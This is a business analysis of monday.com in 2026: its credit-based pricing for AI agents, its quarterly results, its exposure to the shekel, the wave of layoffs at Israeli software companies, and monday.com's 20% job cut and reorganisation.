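The agent raises the bill by two-thirds compared with seats alone. Each run uses about 12 credits, or 12 cents. If a run saves one minute of work by someone who earns $20 an hour, it saves about 33 cents, which is more than the run costs. The company has 2,600 credits left over, enough for notes on about 21 hours of meetings.

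Costs are much less predictable for bigger tasks. monday.com estimates that the same company would use 19,800 credits a month if it asked the sidekick assistant to read 15 tickets a day, explain the background and suggest next steps. Those credits would cost $198, more than the company pays for all ten seats, and it would have to move to the Pro plan to buy that many. An analyst from Jefferies told management on the May call that costs could "balloon" for customers. George replied that customers could see who was using credits and for what. Administrators can also set limits for each user, and they receive warnings at 80% and 100% of the allowance.

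monday service stays outside this system. Sorting and assigning tickets there uses no credits, but seats start at $31 a month, according to Plaky. For support teams, then, monday.com still charges for much of its AI through the seat.

### What happens when a customer needs fewer seats

The new pricing lets monday.com earn money from the agents that investors feared would reduce its seat sales. If the ten-person company finds that only five people still need monday.com, its bill under the old pricing would drop from $120 to $60. Under the new pricing, five seats and 8,000 credits cost $140, more than the company paid for ten seats before it had the agent. But if it uses little AI and buys only the minimum number of credits, it pays $80, and monday.com loses a third of the original $120.

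Lost seat revenue is harder to replace with larger customers, because the minimum number of credits does not grow with the number of seats. The 100-seat customer in the earlier example cut its seat spending by $600 a month when it gave up 30 seats. monday.com would have to sell it 60,000 credits to replace that revenue, enough to run about 11 Customer Request Routers.

Revenue from credits is also worth less than revenue from seats, because monday.com pays Anthropic, OpenAI or Google each time an agent runs, while an extra user on a board costs it very little. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the service, was 89% in the first quarter of 2026. If seats earn that margin, the five-seat customer's credits would need a margin of about 67% for monday.com to make the same gross profit as it did on ten seats. The company has not published the margin on credits.

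Developers can also use monday.com as a gateway to many language models. The company probably earns very little from this service, since its *Models API* page describes the charges as an approximation of what the models cost.

David Hynes of the investment bank Canaccord Genuity asked whether charging by use would protect the gross margin. Glazer still expected the margin to fall to the mid-80s in percentage terms because of computing costs, although he had seen no significant effect yet. At the revenue monday.com forecast for 2026, a drop from 89% to 85% would cost about $59 million, almost a third of its forecast non-GAAP operating profit for the year.

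The new pricing could not change the company's results quickly. Existing customers keep their old terms unless they choose to switch, and George expected to work with them on switching over the next couple of years. Glazer included no effect from the new pricing in the 2026 forecast. Jackson Ader of KeyBanc asked whether customers were already buying fewer seats or whether monday.com was acting before they did. George said demand for seats had not weakened.

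### Competing products

SiliconANGLE noted that four other makers of work-management software, Asana, Atlassian, Smartsheet and ClickUp, had added generative AI over the previous two years. Asana sells AI Studio, which lets users add AI steps to a workflow without code, and has introduced agents called AI Teammates. Atlassian includes Rovo, a set of search, chat and agent tools, with its paid Jira and Confluence subscriptions. Smartsheet has AI tools that write formulas, summarise text and analyse the data in a sheet.

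monday.com's prices were in the middle of the range. Plaky listed Asana's two main paid plans at $10.99 and $24.99 per user per month and ClickUp's at $7 and $12, compared with $9 to $19 at monday.com. These prices do not show what a customer would spend on AI. Airtable, which sells software for building databases and apps, included 15,000 AI credits per user per month in its Team plan in 2025, according to NateF (2025), in *Understanding Your AI Credits*. An Airtable credit may buy more or less work than a monday.com credit, but Airtable's allowance grows with each new user, while monday.com's minimum stays the same.

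Anthropic and OpenAI compete with monday.com more indirectly. Their assistants can write a project plan, sort a list of requests or prepare a report, using data from many programs at once. Both companies also supply monday.com. Mark Murphy of JPMorgan asked management what customers were doing with Claude Code and with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Mann said many had bought Claude and he welcomed it, because outside agents could have accounts and seats on monday.com as well. Zinman said there was a big difference between using Claude alone and using it with colleagues.

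Zinman's distinction is monday.com's best argument. An agent on a shared board can start work when a new request arrives, even if nobody is at a computer. Colleagues can see what it did and take over the next step. A personal assistant can do much of the same work, but someone has to tell the rest of the team about it. Existing customers' legal and security departments have also already approved monday.com as a supplier.

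Cooke, a Canadian seafood company, fits this argument, although the account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in it. Cooke's managers use Claude to draft project plans and find risks, and they keep the results in monday.com, across roughly 200 active and proposed projects. "Now we operate from it," Patti Stevens, Cooke's director of strategy, told Todorova about monday.com.

But Cooke's example also shows how monday.com could keep its customers and still miss most of the new revenue. A company that already pays for Claude can connect it to monday.com without buying extra credits. monday.com would then store the tasks and earn money from seats, while Anthropic would earn the money for the work Claude does. monday.com could respond by charging for outside connections, but customers might then move their data to a competitor that doesn't.

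monday.com's chances therefore look best with large customers that already run shared processes on its boards. A new team of five may already have a Claude or ChatGPT subscription that it uses for many other things. The relaunch also did nothing about the shortage of visitors from Google, and Zinman said on 11 May that demand from potential new customers remained soft, as the company had expected.

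### First-quarter results, 11 May 2026

monday.com reported revenue of $351.3 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 24% on a year earlier and about $12 million above the middle of its guidance. The shares closed 6.72% higher, according to Globes' *monday.com beats analysts, announces strategic change*. The figures below come from *monday.com Announces First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

| | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
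|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $282.3 million | $351.3 million |
| GAAP operating profit | $9.8 million | $19.8 million |
| Non-GAAP operating profit | $40.8 million | $49.0 million |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | 14% | 14% |
| Non-GAAP research and development costs | $53.8 million | $78.4 million |
| Customers with more than $500,000 of ARR | 57 | 99 |

Net dollar retention stayed at 110%, but Glazer now expected it to fall slightly by the end of the year as the effect of earlier price increases disappeared.

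The company raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $1,466 million and $1,474 million. The midpoint was $13 million higher than in February, but first-quarter revenue had beaten guidance by almost exactly that amount, so the forecast for the rest of the year was essentially unchanged. The company expected growth to slow to 18% or 19% in the second quarter, and Glazer said the forecast implied "some moderation" in the second half.

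AI products brought in about 10% of net new ARR, the increase in ARR during the quarter after subtracting cancellations. The LSEG transcript quotes Mann as saying 3%, but Glazer twice said about 10%, and two analysts used the same number. The 3% is probably a transcription error, since the same passage has "sanmina.com" in place of "monday.com".

Ten percent of net new ARR is still a small amount of money. monday.com does not publish its total ARR, but its revenue rose by $17.4 million from the previous quarter, or about $70 million at a yearly rate. A tenth of that is about $7 million, around half a percent of annual revenue. All of it came from vibe, sidekick and the 8-credit AI actions, because the new agents had been on sale for less than a week. By August, customers had logged more than five million interactions with the agents, but that is only about 20 for each of the company's 250,000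 customers.

The company also spent $553 million buying back its own shares during the quarter, at an average of about $76 each. This left it with $1.21 billion in cash and securities.

The company also scaled back its hiring plans. In February, Glazer had planned to increase staff by a mid-teens percentage, which at 15% would have meant roughly 470 more people. By the end of March, monday.com had added 56, for a total of 3,211, and Glazer now expected headcount to stay largely flat for the rest of the year. He attributed this to productivity gains from AI. Mann said that AI had raised output per developer by 32% since 2025 and cut the time to bring products to market by 38%, but he did not explain how the company measured either figure. Research and development costs had grown by 46% in a year, almost twice as fast as revenue. Glazer expected most of the savings from slower hiring to come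 in 2027, because the people hired in earlier years were still on the payroll.

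## Job cuts at Wix and other software companies before July 2026

When monday.com stopped expanding its staff in the spring of 2026, other software companies were already cutting theirs. Atlassian, a monday.com competitor in work management, cut 1,600 jobs in March and replaced its chief technology officer. In Israel, the freelance marketplace Fiverr had cut about a third of its staff in September 2025. Wix, the website-building company where Mann once worked, cut about 1,000 jobs, or 20% of its staff, on 28 May 2026.

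Wix's founder and chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, was one of monday.com's first investors and sits on its board, according to Globes' *AI layoffs mount amid software sector bloodbath*. He cut a fifth of Wix's staff eight weeks before monday.com did the same.

The table lists job cuts at Israeli technology companies before July 2026. Except for Fiverr's, the figures and reasons come mainly from CTech's *Black Thursday*, CTech's *Israeli tech’s day of reckoning*, Ynet's *The AI layoff tsunami* and Globes' *AI pushes Elementor to lay off 100* (2026).

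| Company | Business | Date | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Reported reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | Freelance marketplace | September 2025 | 250 | about a third | Leaner company built around AI |
| Wix | Website building | May 2026 | about 1,000 | 20% | Strong shekel and AI |
| Amdocs | Software for telecoms companies | May 2026 | about 3,000 | 10% | Restructuring |
| Minute Media | Sports media | May 2026 | – | 12% | Costly acquisition in India |
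| AI21 | AI models | by May 2026 | – | 60% | End of its model development |
| Elementor | Website building | June 2026 | about 100 | 30% | AI |

In late May, the payments firm Rapyd and the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne were also each preparing to cut hundreds of jobs. Nearly 6,000 people lost their jobs at Israeli technology companies that month, most of them at Amdocs and Wix, according to Globes' *Tech downsizing seen hitting lawyers, accountants, funds*.

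### Fiverr, September 2025

Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, wanted to rebuild the company as "an AI-focused infrastructure" with fewer layers of management. He called this a return to being a startup.

Fiverr's shares lost about 58% in the year to July 2026, a period that began two months before the company cut jobs. Over the same 12 months, Wix's shares lost 67% and monday.com's about 75%, Globes reported.

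### Wix, May 2026

Israeli newspapers reported Wix's plans on Monday 25 May, and Abrahami confirmed them in a letter to employees that Thursday. The first of his two reasons was the strengthening shekel. CTech's *Wix confirms 20% layoffs as CEO warns of AI era reset* quotes him as saying it was rising against the dollar "almost every day". Most of Wix's teams work in Israel and are paid in shekels, while most of its revenue is in dollars. Abrahami wrote that this put "structural pressure" on the company, according to Globes' *Wix CEO blames strong shekel for layoffs*.

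His second reason was AI. He called it the biggest change in how companies are built since the 1970s and said Wix had to become faster and flatter to compete. Wix had already created new roles for people who work mainly with AI tools. It would now remove layers of management, which he acknowledged "also means a smaller number of people".

This is mostly an argument about how to organise a company. It does not show that AI could already do the work of the 1,000 people who left, and Abrahami seems to have doubted that it could do much more. "We all give too much credit to AI and what it can do," he said on the podcast 20VC. He said he would be happy to run Wix with 2,000 employees and AI agents for the rest, but was not sure it was possible.

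When the American software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs in 2025, its chief executive said that AI had reduced the number of people the company needed. Intuit, another American software company, cut 3,000 jobs in May 2026 to focus on AI products, but its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told CNBC that the decision had "nothing to do with AI".

Wix also had financial reasons of its own to cut jobs. It had made a loss in the first quarter, and its shares had fallen by about half since the start of the year. The company was worth about $2 billion, down from roughly $20 billion at its peak in 2021. It had tried to support its share price by buying back 30% of its shares for $1.6 billion, at $92 each, but the price then fell another 42% to around $53, according to CTech's *Wix’s historic cuts could become a turning point for Israeli high-tech* (2026). The same article said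 Wix was widely seen as having too many employees for its size.

The shares barely moved after the layoff announcement. CTech took this to mean that investors thought the cuts were necessary, and perhaps too small. A simpler explanation is that the news had been public since Monday.

### What the cuts did for Wix's finances

In June, Wix published estimates of the savings and costs of its restructuring, according to CTech's *After slashing 20% of staff, Wix warns of slower growth in 2026* (2026).

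| Item | Wix's estimate |
|---|---|
| One-off charges, mainly severance | $30–35 million |
| Savings in 2026 | about $70 million |
| Savings in a full year | about $150 million |
| Reduction in the 2026 revenue forecast | about $25 million |
| Reduction in the 2026 bookings forecast | about $50 million |

Wix would save about $150,000 a year for each job cut, including overheads such as office space. At that rate, it would recover the severance costs within about three months.

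But Wix also expected to sell less. Bookings are the value of customers' orders, so part of the $50 million in bookings would have become revenue only after 2026. Wix lowered its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from a mid-teens percentage to a low to mid-teens percentage.

Wix blamed its lower 2026 outlook on both the reorganisation and weak sales in its partners business, which serves professional website builders. That business brings in about 38% of Wix's revenue, and its 19% growth in the first quarter had already disappointed analysts, according to Ynet's *Wix cuts 2026 outlook* (2026). The layoffs therefore cannot explain the whole downgrade, though Wix did expect to lose some sales by dropping products and dismissing a fifth of its staff.

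### How a strong shekel raises costs

An Israeli software company usually earns dollars and pays its local staff in shekels. An engineer's monthly salary of 50,000 shekels costs the company about $13,500 at 3.7 shekels to the dollar and about $16,700 at 3.0.

The engineer has had no pay rise, but the cost in dollars has risen by 23%, or nearly $38,000 a year. For 100 such engineers, the company needs an extra $3.8 million a year, while its American customers still pay the same prices.

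The exchange rate did move by about that much. It was around three shekels to the dollar in late May 2026. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that the shekel had gained about 7% since the start of the year, after about 14% in 2025, and was at a 33-year high. Working backwards from those percentages gives the approximate rates below.

| Date | Shekels per dollar | Cost of a 50,000-shekel salary |
|---|---|---|
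| End of 2024 | about 3.65 | $13,700 |
| End of 2025 | about 3.2 | $15,600 |
| Late May 2026 | about 3.0 | $16,700 |

monday.com gives the shekel's rise in 2025 as 12.5%, but there is no real disagreement. If a dollar buys 12.5% fewer shekels, a shekel costs about 14% more dollars, and the second figure is the one that matters for a company paying salaries. CTech reported that Israeli technology workers had become about 20% more expensive in dollars since the beginning of 2026. The exchange rates suggest that an increase of that size took about a year.

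Companies have few good ways to avoid this cost. They can raise prices, but competitors elsewhere do not have the same problem and so do not have to raise theirs. They can also hire in other countries. The founder of Sunsay, an Israeli AI therapy startup, said he would hire all his employees abroad if he could, according to Ynet's *‘AI washing’ masks true drivers behind Israeli tech layoffs and hiring freezes*.

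Many companies first froze hiring in Israel and waited to see whether the shekel would weaken. On 25 May the Bank of Israel cut its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, which would normally make a currency less attractive to investors, but the shekel stayed strong. CTech argued that this persuaded managers to stop waiting, and that recent layoffs at Meta and Intuit had made it easier for them to announce their own.

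A stronger shekel can also cancel out the savings from a layoff. In its outlook for the second half of 2026, carried by the share-trading platform Webull, Wix expected research and development costs to stay about the same because the shekel's rise would offset its savings from reorganising.

### monday.com's exposure to the shekel

monday.com has 55% of its employees in Israel but pays only about 25% of its expenses in shekels. Part of the explanation is probably its large budget for advertising and for sales staff in other countries. The shekel share was 21% in 2024, according to its *Form 20-F*.

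The company estimated that a 5% fall in the dollar against the shekel would have raised its 2025 costs by about 1%. On expenses of $1.2 billion, that is about $12 million, or 7% of the year's non-GAAP operating profit.

monday.com protects itself partly through hedging, which means agreeing in advance on the rate at which it will exchange dollars for shekels. At the end of 2025 it had contracts worth $188.1 million, all ending in 2026. That was about 60% of what it had spent in shekels in 2025. When a contract ends, the company has to make the next one at the new exchange rate, so hedging mostly delays the extra cost.

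The company also publishes an estimate of how much exchange rates reduced its non-GAAP operating margin. The dollar amounts below are calculated from its revenue.

| Period | Effect on margin, percentage points | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | −1.8 | $6.0 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | −1.9 | $6.7 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −2.1 | $7.7 million |

The effect of exchange rates was growing slowly. They reduced monday.com's non-GAAP operating profit by roughly $14 million in the first half of 2026, from about $124 million to $110 million. In May the company assumed that exchange rates would lower its full-year margin by one to two percentage points, or about $15 million to $29 million.

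The weak dollar also helped, because monday.com charges some customers in other currencies. It added about 1.1 percentage points to revenue growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's release *Second quarter revenue of $364.6 million grew 22% year-over-year* (2026).

On the August call with analysts, Mann said the stronger shekel was one reason research and development was taking a larger share of revenue, since most of the staff who do that work are in Israel (LSEG's *Q2 2026 monday.com Ltd. Earnings Call* (2026)). The shekel did contribute, but even if monday.com had paid all of these costs in shekels and had not hedged, a 20% rise in the currency would account for less than half of their 46% increase in the year to the first quarter.

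### Was the shekel the main reason for the cuts?

The shekel is a more plausible explanation for the cuts at Wix than for those at most of the other companies. About 900 of the 1,000 people Wix dismissed worked in Israel, according to Ynet, although only a little over 60% of its 5,277 employees were based there. Wix cut roughly a quarter of its Israeli staff and about one in twenty of its staff elsewhere.

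Israeli salaries could explain that pattern, but so could the location of Wix's staff. Unlike many Israeli software companies, Wix kept much of its marketing and business staff in Israel, so cuts in those departments would also fall mainly on Israelis.

Amdocs planned to dismiss about 3,000 people, but only hundreds were in Israel. SentinelOne was preparing to cut hundreds of jobs, including dozens in Israel. A strong shekel does not make an employee in Texas or India more expensive, so it cannot be the main reason for cuts that were mostly abroad.

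CTech argued that each company had its own problems, which AI and the shekel made worse. Rapyd had hired aggressively during the boom years, and Amdocs had cut staff many times before. In its letter to employees, Rapyd nevertheless described a company "operated by AI".

### Companies that were still growing

Shrinking sales were not a common cause of these layoffs. Wix was still forecasting revenue growth in the mid-teens when it announced its cuts. SentinelOne was also growing, with annualized revenue above $1 billion, but it was struggling to make much profit.

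monday.com was growing faster than Wix, with a forecast of 19% to 20% for the year. It was also profitable, while Wix had just reported a loss. Both companies had spent heavily on their own shares without stopping the fall in the price.

In 2025 Wix bought Base44, whose software builds apps much as monday vibe does. Base44's ARR grew from a few million dollars to about $150 million in a year, while all of monday.com's AI products together added about $7 million of ARR in the first quarter of 2026. This gave Wix an advantage, because it could cut jobs in its older business and spend more on a product that was already selling well, while monday.com had yet to show that it had such a product.

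## 22 July 2026: the layoffs are announced

In June 2026, a few weeks after Wix cut a fifth of its staff, Zinman rejected that approach for monday.com. He said AI would only increase the number of people the company employed (Weisberg, 2026, *Monday insisted there was no need for extensive layoffs*, Globes, Hebrew edition). Glazer had been more cautious in May, telling analysts to expect a largely flat headcount. On Wednesday 22 July, monday.com announced it would cut about 620 jobs.

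Gilead (2026) reported the layoffs in *Extensive layoffs at Monday*, published on Globes' Hebrew site at 10:58 Israel time, more than five hours before regular trading opened on Nasdaq. Monday.com explained the decision in a filing for investors and a letter to its staff.

### The filing and the letter

Foreign companies listed in the United States use Form 6-K to report important news between their annual reports. monday.com filed one to announce a restructuring plan that would cut about 20% of its workforce. It said the plan would support "a leaner, more focused operating model" while it kept investing in AI. *‘Painful Decision’* (Kovar, 2026), in the trade magazine CRN, quotes the filing and dates it to 22 July. The Next Web's *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce* dates it to Tuesday, a day too early.

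Mann and Zinman addressed their letter to employees, and Zinman posted it publicly on LinkedIn. They wrote that over the past nine months the company had moved from helping customers manage work to "doing the work" for them, with people and AI agents in one workspace. They said the company's existing organisation no longer suited that aim, so they would remove layers of management, give teams more independence and change how the company sells. They called the layoffs their most painful decision since founding monday.com and took full responsibility.

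Employees also received a set of questions and answers, which CTech's *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce as it restructures for the AI era* quotes at length. In it, management said that the company's own use of AI had not caused the layoffs and that it had not made the decision "to reduce costs or replace people with AI". It blamed slow work, saying tasks that should take a few days were taking months because of meetings and friction.

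| | Form 6-K | Letter to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors and the regulator | Employees, then anyone on LinkedIn |
| Size of the cut | About 20% of the workforce | About 620 people, or 20% |
| Reason given | A leaner operating model for the AI strategy | An organisation that no longer fits the new vision |
| Money | Charges of $45–55 million | Most of the savings to go back into the business |
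| Hiring | To continue in key areas | Some new roles, some changed ones |

The filing suggested to investors that costs would fall, but the letter suggested to employees that the company would keep spending nearly as much, on different things. "Improving margins was not the purpose of this decision," Mann and Zinman wrote.

The company's denial in its statement to the press was narrower than the one in its answers to staff. Ynet's *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce in AI overhaul* reports that monday.com denied the layoffs were a "short-term" way of cutting costs, which leaves room for lower costs in the long term.

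### How many jobs, and where

monday.com had 3,211 employees at the end of March 2026. Without the 620, it would have about 2,600. The company had added roughly 650 people during 2025, so the layoffs undid about a year's growth in staff.

Some early reports gave the number as 630. Globes used that figure in its first Hebrew report and in its 12:41 English report, *monday.com to lay off 630, as it adapts to AI* (2026). Orbach's *Huge cuts at Monday* (2026), published on Ynet's Hebrew site at 11:10, had already given the number as 620. A later version of the Globes report, *monday.com to lay off 620, as it adapts to AI*, has a changed headline and opening paragraph but still has "about 630 employees" in its quotation from the letter.

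Globes did not explain the change. Its quotations seem to be translated from Hebrew, since they have "We are the owners" where the English letter has "We own it", so the 630 may come from a Hebrew or earlier version of the letter. The 630 is also almost exactly 20% of the 3,155 people monday.com employed at the end of 2025. The better figure is 620, the number in the letter Zinman published.

About 350 of the jobs were in Tel Aviv. Globes' English reports describe this as half of the staff at the company's development centre there. That is probably a mistranslation, because according to Globes' Hebrew headline, more than half of the *dismissed* employees worked in Israel. Maariv's *The most painful decision*, citing estimates, put Israel's share of the layoffs at about half.

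The table compares the cuts with the number of employees in the annual report for 2025.

| | Employees, end of 2025 | Jobs cut | Share cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1,729 | about 350 | 20% |
| Other countries | 1,426 | about 270 | 19% |
| Total | 3,155 | about 620 | 20% |

monday.com cut about as deeply abroad as at home, whereas Wix's cuts had fallen mainly on its Israeli staff. A company that mainly wanted to escape the strong shekel would probably have cut more in Israel.

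It is not known how the other 270 jobs were divided between countries, or which departments lost the most people. When CRN asked for more information, monday.com's spokespeople referred the magazine to the filing and the letter. The plans to remove management layers and change the sales model suggest that managers and people who deal with customers were among those affected.

### Severance and the right to a hearing

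monday.com promised departing employees financial assistance, earlier vesting of their shares, continued medical cover and emotional support, according to The Jerusalem Post's *monday.com to cut 20% of global workforce*. Mann and Zinman also wrote that they were approaching other technology companies that were hiring, to help people find new jobs.

Payments to individual employees are not public, but monday.com expected to spend $30 million to $35 million on severance, benefits and related costs, an average of about $48,000 to $56,000 for each of the 620 people. Wix expected the same total in one-off charges for about 1,000 people, or about $30,000 to $35,000 each. The average at monday.com may be higher because of more generous terms, higher salaries or a different mix of countries.

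Israeli law required some of the money. The *Severance Pay Law* of 1963, as published by the National Insurance Institute, requires employers to pay severance to anyone they dismiss after a year of continuous work. Because monday.com had been hiring quickly until early 2026, some of the employees laid off may not have worked there long enough to qualify.

Israeli employees are also entitled to a hearing where they can argue for keeping their jobs, and the employer is supposed to listen before deciding. In *Hearing before dismissal* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site Walla, the labour lawyer Shani Marom warned that an employer who has decided in advance runs a legal risk.

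Hearings are awkward in mass layoffs because the company has usually decided how many people will go before it hears any of them. When the chipmaker Intel cut jobs in Israel, it let the employees it had selected choose between a voluntary retirement package and a formal hearing, according to CTech's *Intel issues ultimatum to employees*. How monday.com conducted its hearings is not known.

### The expected cost

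monday.com expected net charges of $45 million to $55 million, most of them in the second half of 2026. Benzinga's *monday.com Slashes 20% of Jobs to Double Down on AI* (2026) gives the parts:

| Item | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Severance, benefits and related costs | $30–35 million |
| Write-down of office space | $30–35 million |
| Credit for share-based pay | about −$15 million |
| Net charges | $45–55 million |

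The severance, mostly a cash cost, was small for a company that had held $1.21 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. About a month before the layoffs, monday.com had launched an investment arm, Monday Ventures, with up to $200 million for AI start-ups. Its first commitment of $50 million was about equal to the net cost of the restructuring.

The office charge, by contrast, is an impairment, which involves no cash payment when the company records it. When a company rents an office for several years, its accounts show the right to use that office as an asset. If the company no longer needs the space, the asset is worth less, and the company records the loss. It still owes the rent until the lease ends or another tenant takes over.

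At the end of 2025, monday.com planned to expand its Tel Aviv headquarters by half, or about 115,000 square feet, during 2026. By July it had postponed an expansion at the EcoTower complex and was temporarily adding three floors in the nearby Sonol Tower instead, CTech reported. CTech puts the postponed expansion at 1,000 square metres, less than a tenth of the expansion planned in the annual report, so the figure may be missing a zero. An impairment of $30 million or more must cover much more than 1,000 square metres, since it would otherwise come to at least $30,000 per square metre.

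#### Why lost share awards reduce the cost

monday.com pays its staff partly in share awards, which an employee receives only after staying for a set time. The company does not wait until then to record the cost. It takes the value of the award on the day it was granted and spreads it over the waiting period. If the employee leaves too early and loses the award, the company reverses the cost it has already recorded, and this reversal is the credit.

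Suppose an employee was promised 100 shares at the end of 2024, when the price was about $235, if she stayed for three years. The award would cost the company $23,500 in its accounts, and by the middle of 2026 it would have recorded half of that, or $11,750. If she then lost her job and the award with it, the company would subtract the $11,750 from its costs.

By then the shares were worth only about $73 each, or $7,300 in total. The company's credit, which brings in no cash, can be larger than the employee's loss because the accounts still use the old price. The calculation for the real awards is more complicated, because awards that vest in stages leave less to reverse and monday.com was also letting some awards vest early.

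A week before the layoffs, monday.com's board cancelled 10.875 million shares reserved for future staff awards. This separate decision did not contribute to the credit, because nobody had been promised those shares and there was no recorded cost to reverse. Employees kept the awards they already had. The company said it wanted to avoid diluting existing shareholders unnecessarily. With the company valued at roughly $3 billion, the cancelled reserve equalled about a quarter of its existing shares.

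### A higher profit forecast

On the same day, monday.com updated its guidance for 2026.

| | Earlier guidance | Guidance on 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 19–20% | 19–20% |
| Non-GAAP operating margin | about 13% | about 15% |
| Adjusted free cash flow, as a share of revenue | 19–20% | 19–20% |

The company also said it expected its full-year results to match or exceed its May guidance, and that it would keep hiring in selected areas.

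Two extra percentage points of margin on revenue of about $1.47 billion would add about $29 million to forecast non-GAAP operating profit, raising it 15%, from roughly $191 million to $220 million. Monday.com still assumed that exchange rates would reduce its margin by one to two points, so a weaker shekel does not explain the increase.

This is hard to reconcile with reading the letter as a promise to put all the savings back into the business. But Mann and Zinman promised to reinvest only "the vast majority" of the savings, and they gave no date. Part of the $29 million may also have come from better trading or from the slower hiring earlier in the year. The cuts came in late July, so they could lower salary costs for only a few months of 2026, and a full year's savings should be considerably larger.

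The 15% margin excludes the restructuring charges. Those charges are 3% to 4% of the year's revenue, more than the two points monday.com had added to its forecast. GAAP profit includes the charges, so the restructuring would probably lower it in 2026 and raise it only later.

### The first reactions

Before regular trading opened in New York, monday.com's shares were up 1.87% at $74.20. They then fell by more than 4%, according to Ynet's *Monday.com made its AI bet, now investors want their ‘pound of flesh’*. Webull's later article, *monday.com (MNDY) Is Down 8.4%*, reports a larger fall, probably over several days. The shares had already lost about half their value since the start of the year.

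Ynet argued that investors had wanted proof of discipline and that the layoffs were meant to provide it. Investors sold the shares despite a higher profit forecast. They may have read the cuts as a sign of trouble, or doubted that the company could reorganise its sales teams without losing business. One day's trading isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from ordinary movements in software shares.

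The Israeli press was sceptical of the company's reasons for the layoffs. Ynet found its denial of cost-cutting "difficult to sustain" and pointed to the higher margin, the reduced office space and the move towards charging for AI use. The margin and the office space are good evidence that monday.com expected to spend less in some areas. The change in charging is weaker evidence, since a company could change its prices without dismissing anyone.

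Weisberg contrasted the layoffs with Zinman's assurances in June. The Hebrew article *Monday laid off hundreds of employees, but insists* (2026), published by Walla four days after the announcement, asked why hundreds of people had lost their jobs if AI was not replacing them. The letter's answer is that the company wanted a different organisation, but it does not explain why that organisation had to be a fifth smaller.

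Criticism continued into August, when Mann and Zinman asked shareholders to raise their pay to $14 million each (Habib-Valdhorn, 2026, *14 million dollars*). The company told staff that the request had nothing to do with the layoffs (Gilead, 2026, *Monday explains to its employees*).

The trade press was less hostile. UC Today took the figures as a sign of confidence, while The Next Web left open whether the restructuring was a real change of strategy or "AI washing" (blaming AI for decisions made for other reasons).

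Tyler Manee, who runs the American consultancy Ability Ops, expected little effect on his own business. His 13-person firm sets up monday.com's software for customers and was the company's partner of the year in 2025, so he has an interest in its success. He told CRN that monday.com came from the era before AI and was now "restructuring for the era of AI". He said the layoffs would encourage his firm to use more AI, but that it would have done so anyway.

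Manee did not think AI could replace his staff. They could use it to build a demonstration from the transcript of a customer call in an hour, and a first draft of a customer's account within a day. But he estimated that AI did only 80% of the work, because someone still had to adjust the result and teach the customer's team to use it. monday.com similarly said that its customers needed more help on site to start using its AI products.

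## How the company removed layers of management

Mann and Zinman expected the three changes in their letter, to management layers, teams and sales, to make monday.com faster.

A layer of management is one level of bosses between an employee and the chief executives. A developer's idea for a new feature might go to a team leader, a director and a vice-president before anyone approves it, and can wait at each step. Removing the director saves time only if the team leader can now approve more ideas. Otherwise the same requests go to a busier vice-president. monday.com said it wanted smaller teams with "broader and clearer ownership over projects", The Jerusalem Post reported. Mann spoke of "real decision-making authority" on the August call with analysts.

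### Separate teams for CRM and service

On that call, Zinman said monday CRM and monday service, for example, would each have their own product developers, way of selling and investment plan, according to the LSEG transcript. He said this would make them less dependent on other teams.

Suppose the monday service team wants to add a timer to boards that shows how long each customer has been waiting. If another team controls the code for boards, the request joins that team's queue. With its own developers, the service team can build the timer itself. But the CRM team might build a similar one. monday.com would then pay for the work twice, and customers who use both products would have to learn two versions.

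CTech's *Monday is doing almost everything right. Wall Street still isn’t convinced* suggested that large customers might prefer monday.com because its products could share one AI layer. Separate development teams make a shared layer harder to maintain. Having separate sales teams could annoy a customer like the European logistics company, which bought three products in one deal.

monday dev, the product for software developers, did not get the same treatment. Zinman said it had received less attention because developers' work had changed so much over the past year, and that the company was rethinking its strategy for the product.

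### Closer to customers, but mainly the large ones

The third change was to how the company finds, sells to and supports customers, which it calls its go-to-market model. According to Kovar, Zinman wrote that staff would spend more time at customers' offices and that the company would create some new roles and adapt others.

George told analysts that the cuts in his sales organisation fell mainly on staff without a personal sales target and staff who served smaller customers. He wanted outside partners to take on more of the smaller customers because that was "a much more efficient sale". Many small customers will therefore probably have less contact with monday.com and more with consulting firms such as Ability Ops.

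George expected the number of salespeople for medium-sized and large customers to grow during 2026. Later in the call, Matt Bullock of Bank of America asked whether the number of sales representatives for large customers would keep growing by more than 20% a year. Zinman replied, "Overall, we expect it to be flat." He may have meant the growth rate or the number of people, and nobody asked him to clarify.

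### monday Frontier

In August, George and Zinman also said they would expand a team of forward deployed engineers, who work directly with customers to deploy AI. Zinman said many customers wanted to adopt AI but didn't know how. By late October the company had a new organisation for this, monday Frontier. It combines deployment engineers with managed services, in which monday.com runs part of the work for the customer. Its staff look for bottlenecks in a customer's business and try to launch AI projects within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Autonomous agents need deployment experts to pay off* (2026).

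Built In's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer, Strategic Deployments* describes one of these roles at monday.com. The engineer works with a single high-value customer, including its top executives, and is responsible for the whole project, from understanding the problem to introducing the finished system to the customer's teams. The table compares this role with ordinary customer support.

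| | Ordinary support | Forward deployed engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A question or fault | A slow or expensive process |
| Customers per employee | Many | One, in the advertised role |
| Main contacts | Users and administrators | Executives and technical staff |
| Main work | Explaining or fixing the software | Designing and building a system |
| End of the job | The software works | The customer's teams use the new system |

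A hypothetical insurer takes nine days to settle a simple claim. If its administrator asks how to give an AI agent access to the claims board, a support employee can explain the settings. A deployment engineer would study the claims process, perhaps find that most of the nine days are spent waiting for a missing document, and build an agent that asks for it on the first day.

This service is expensive to provide. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, a customer paying $500,000 a year might justify one, but a customer paying $20,000 cannot. In the second quarter of 2026, monday.com had about 250,000 customers, of which 114 were above $500,000. An engineer could serve several customers in a year by moving on when each project ends, but the service would still suit only a small share of customers.

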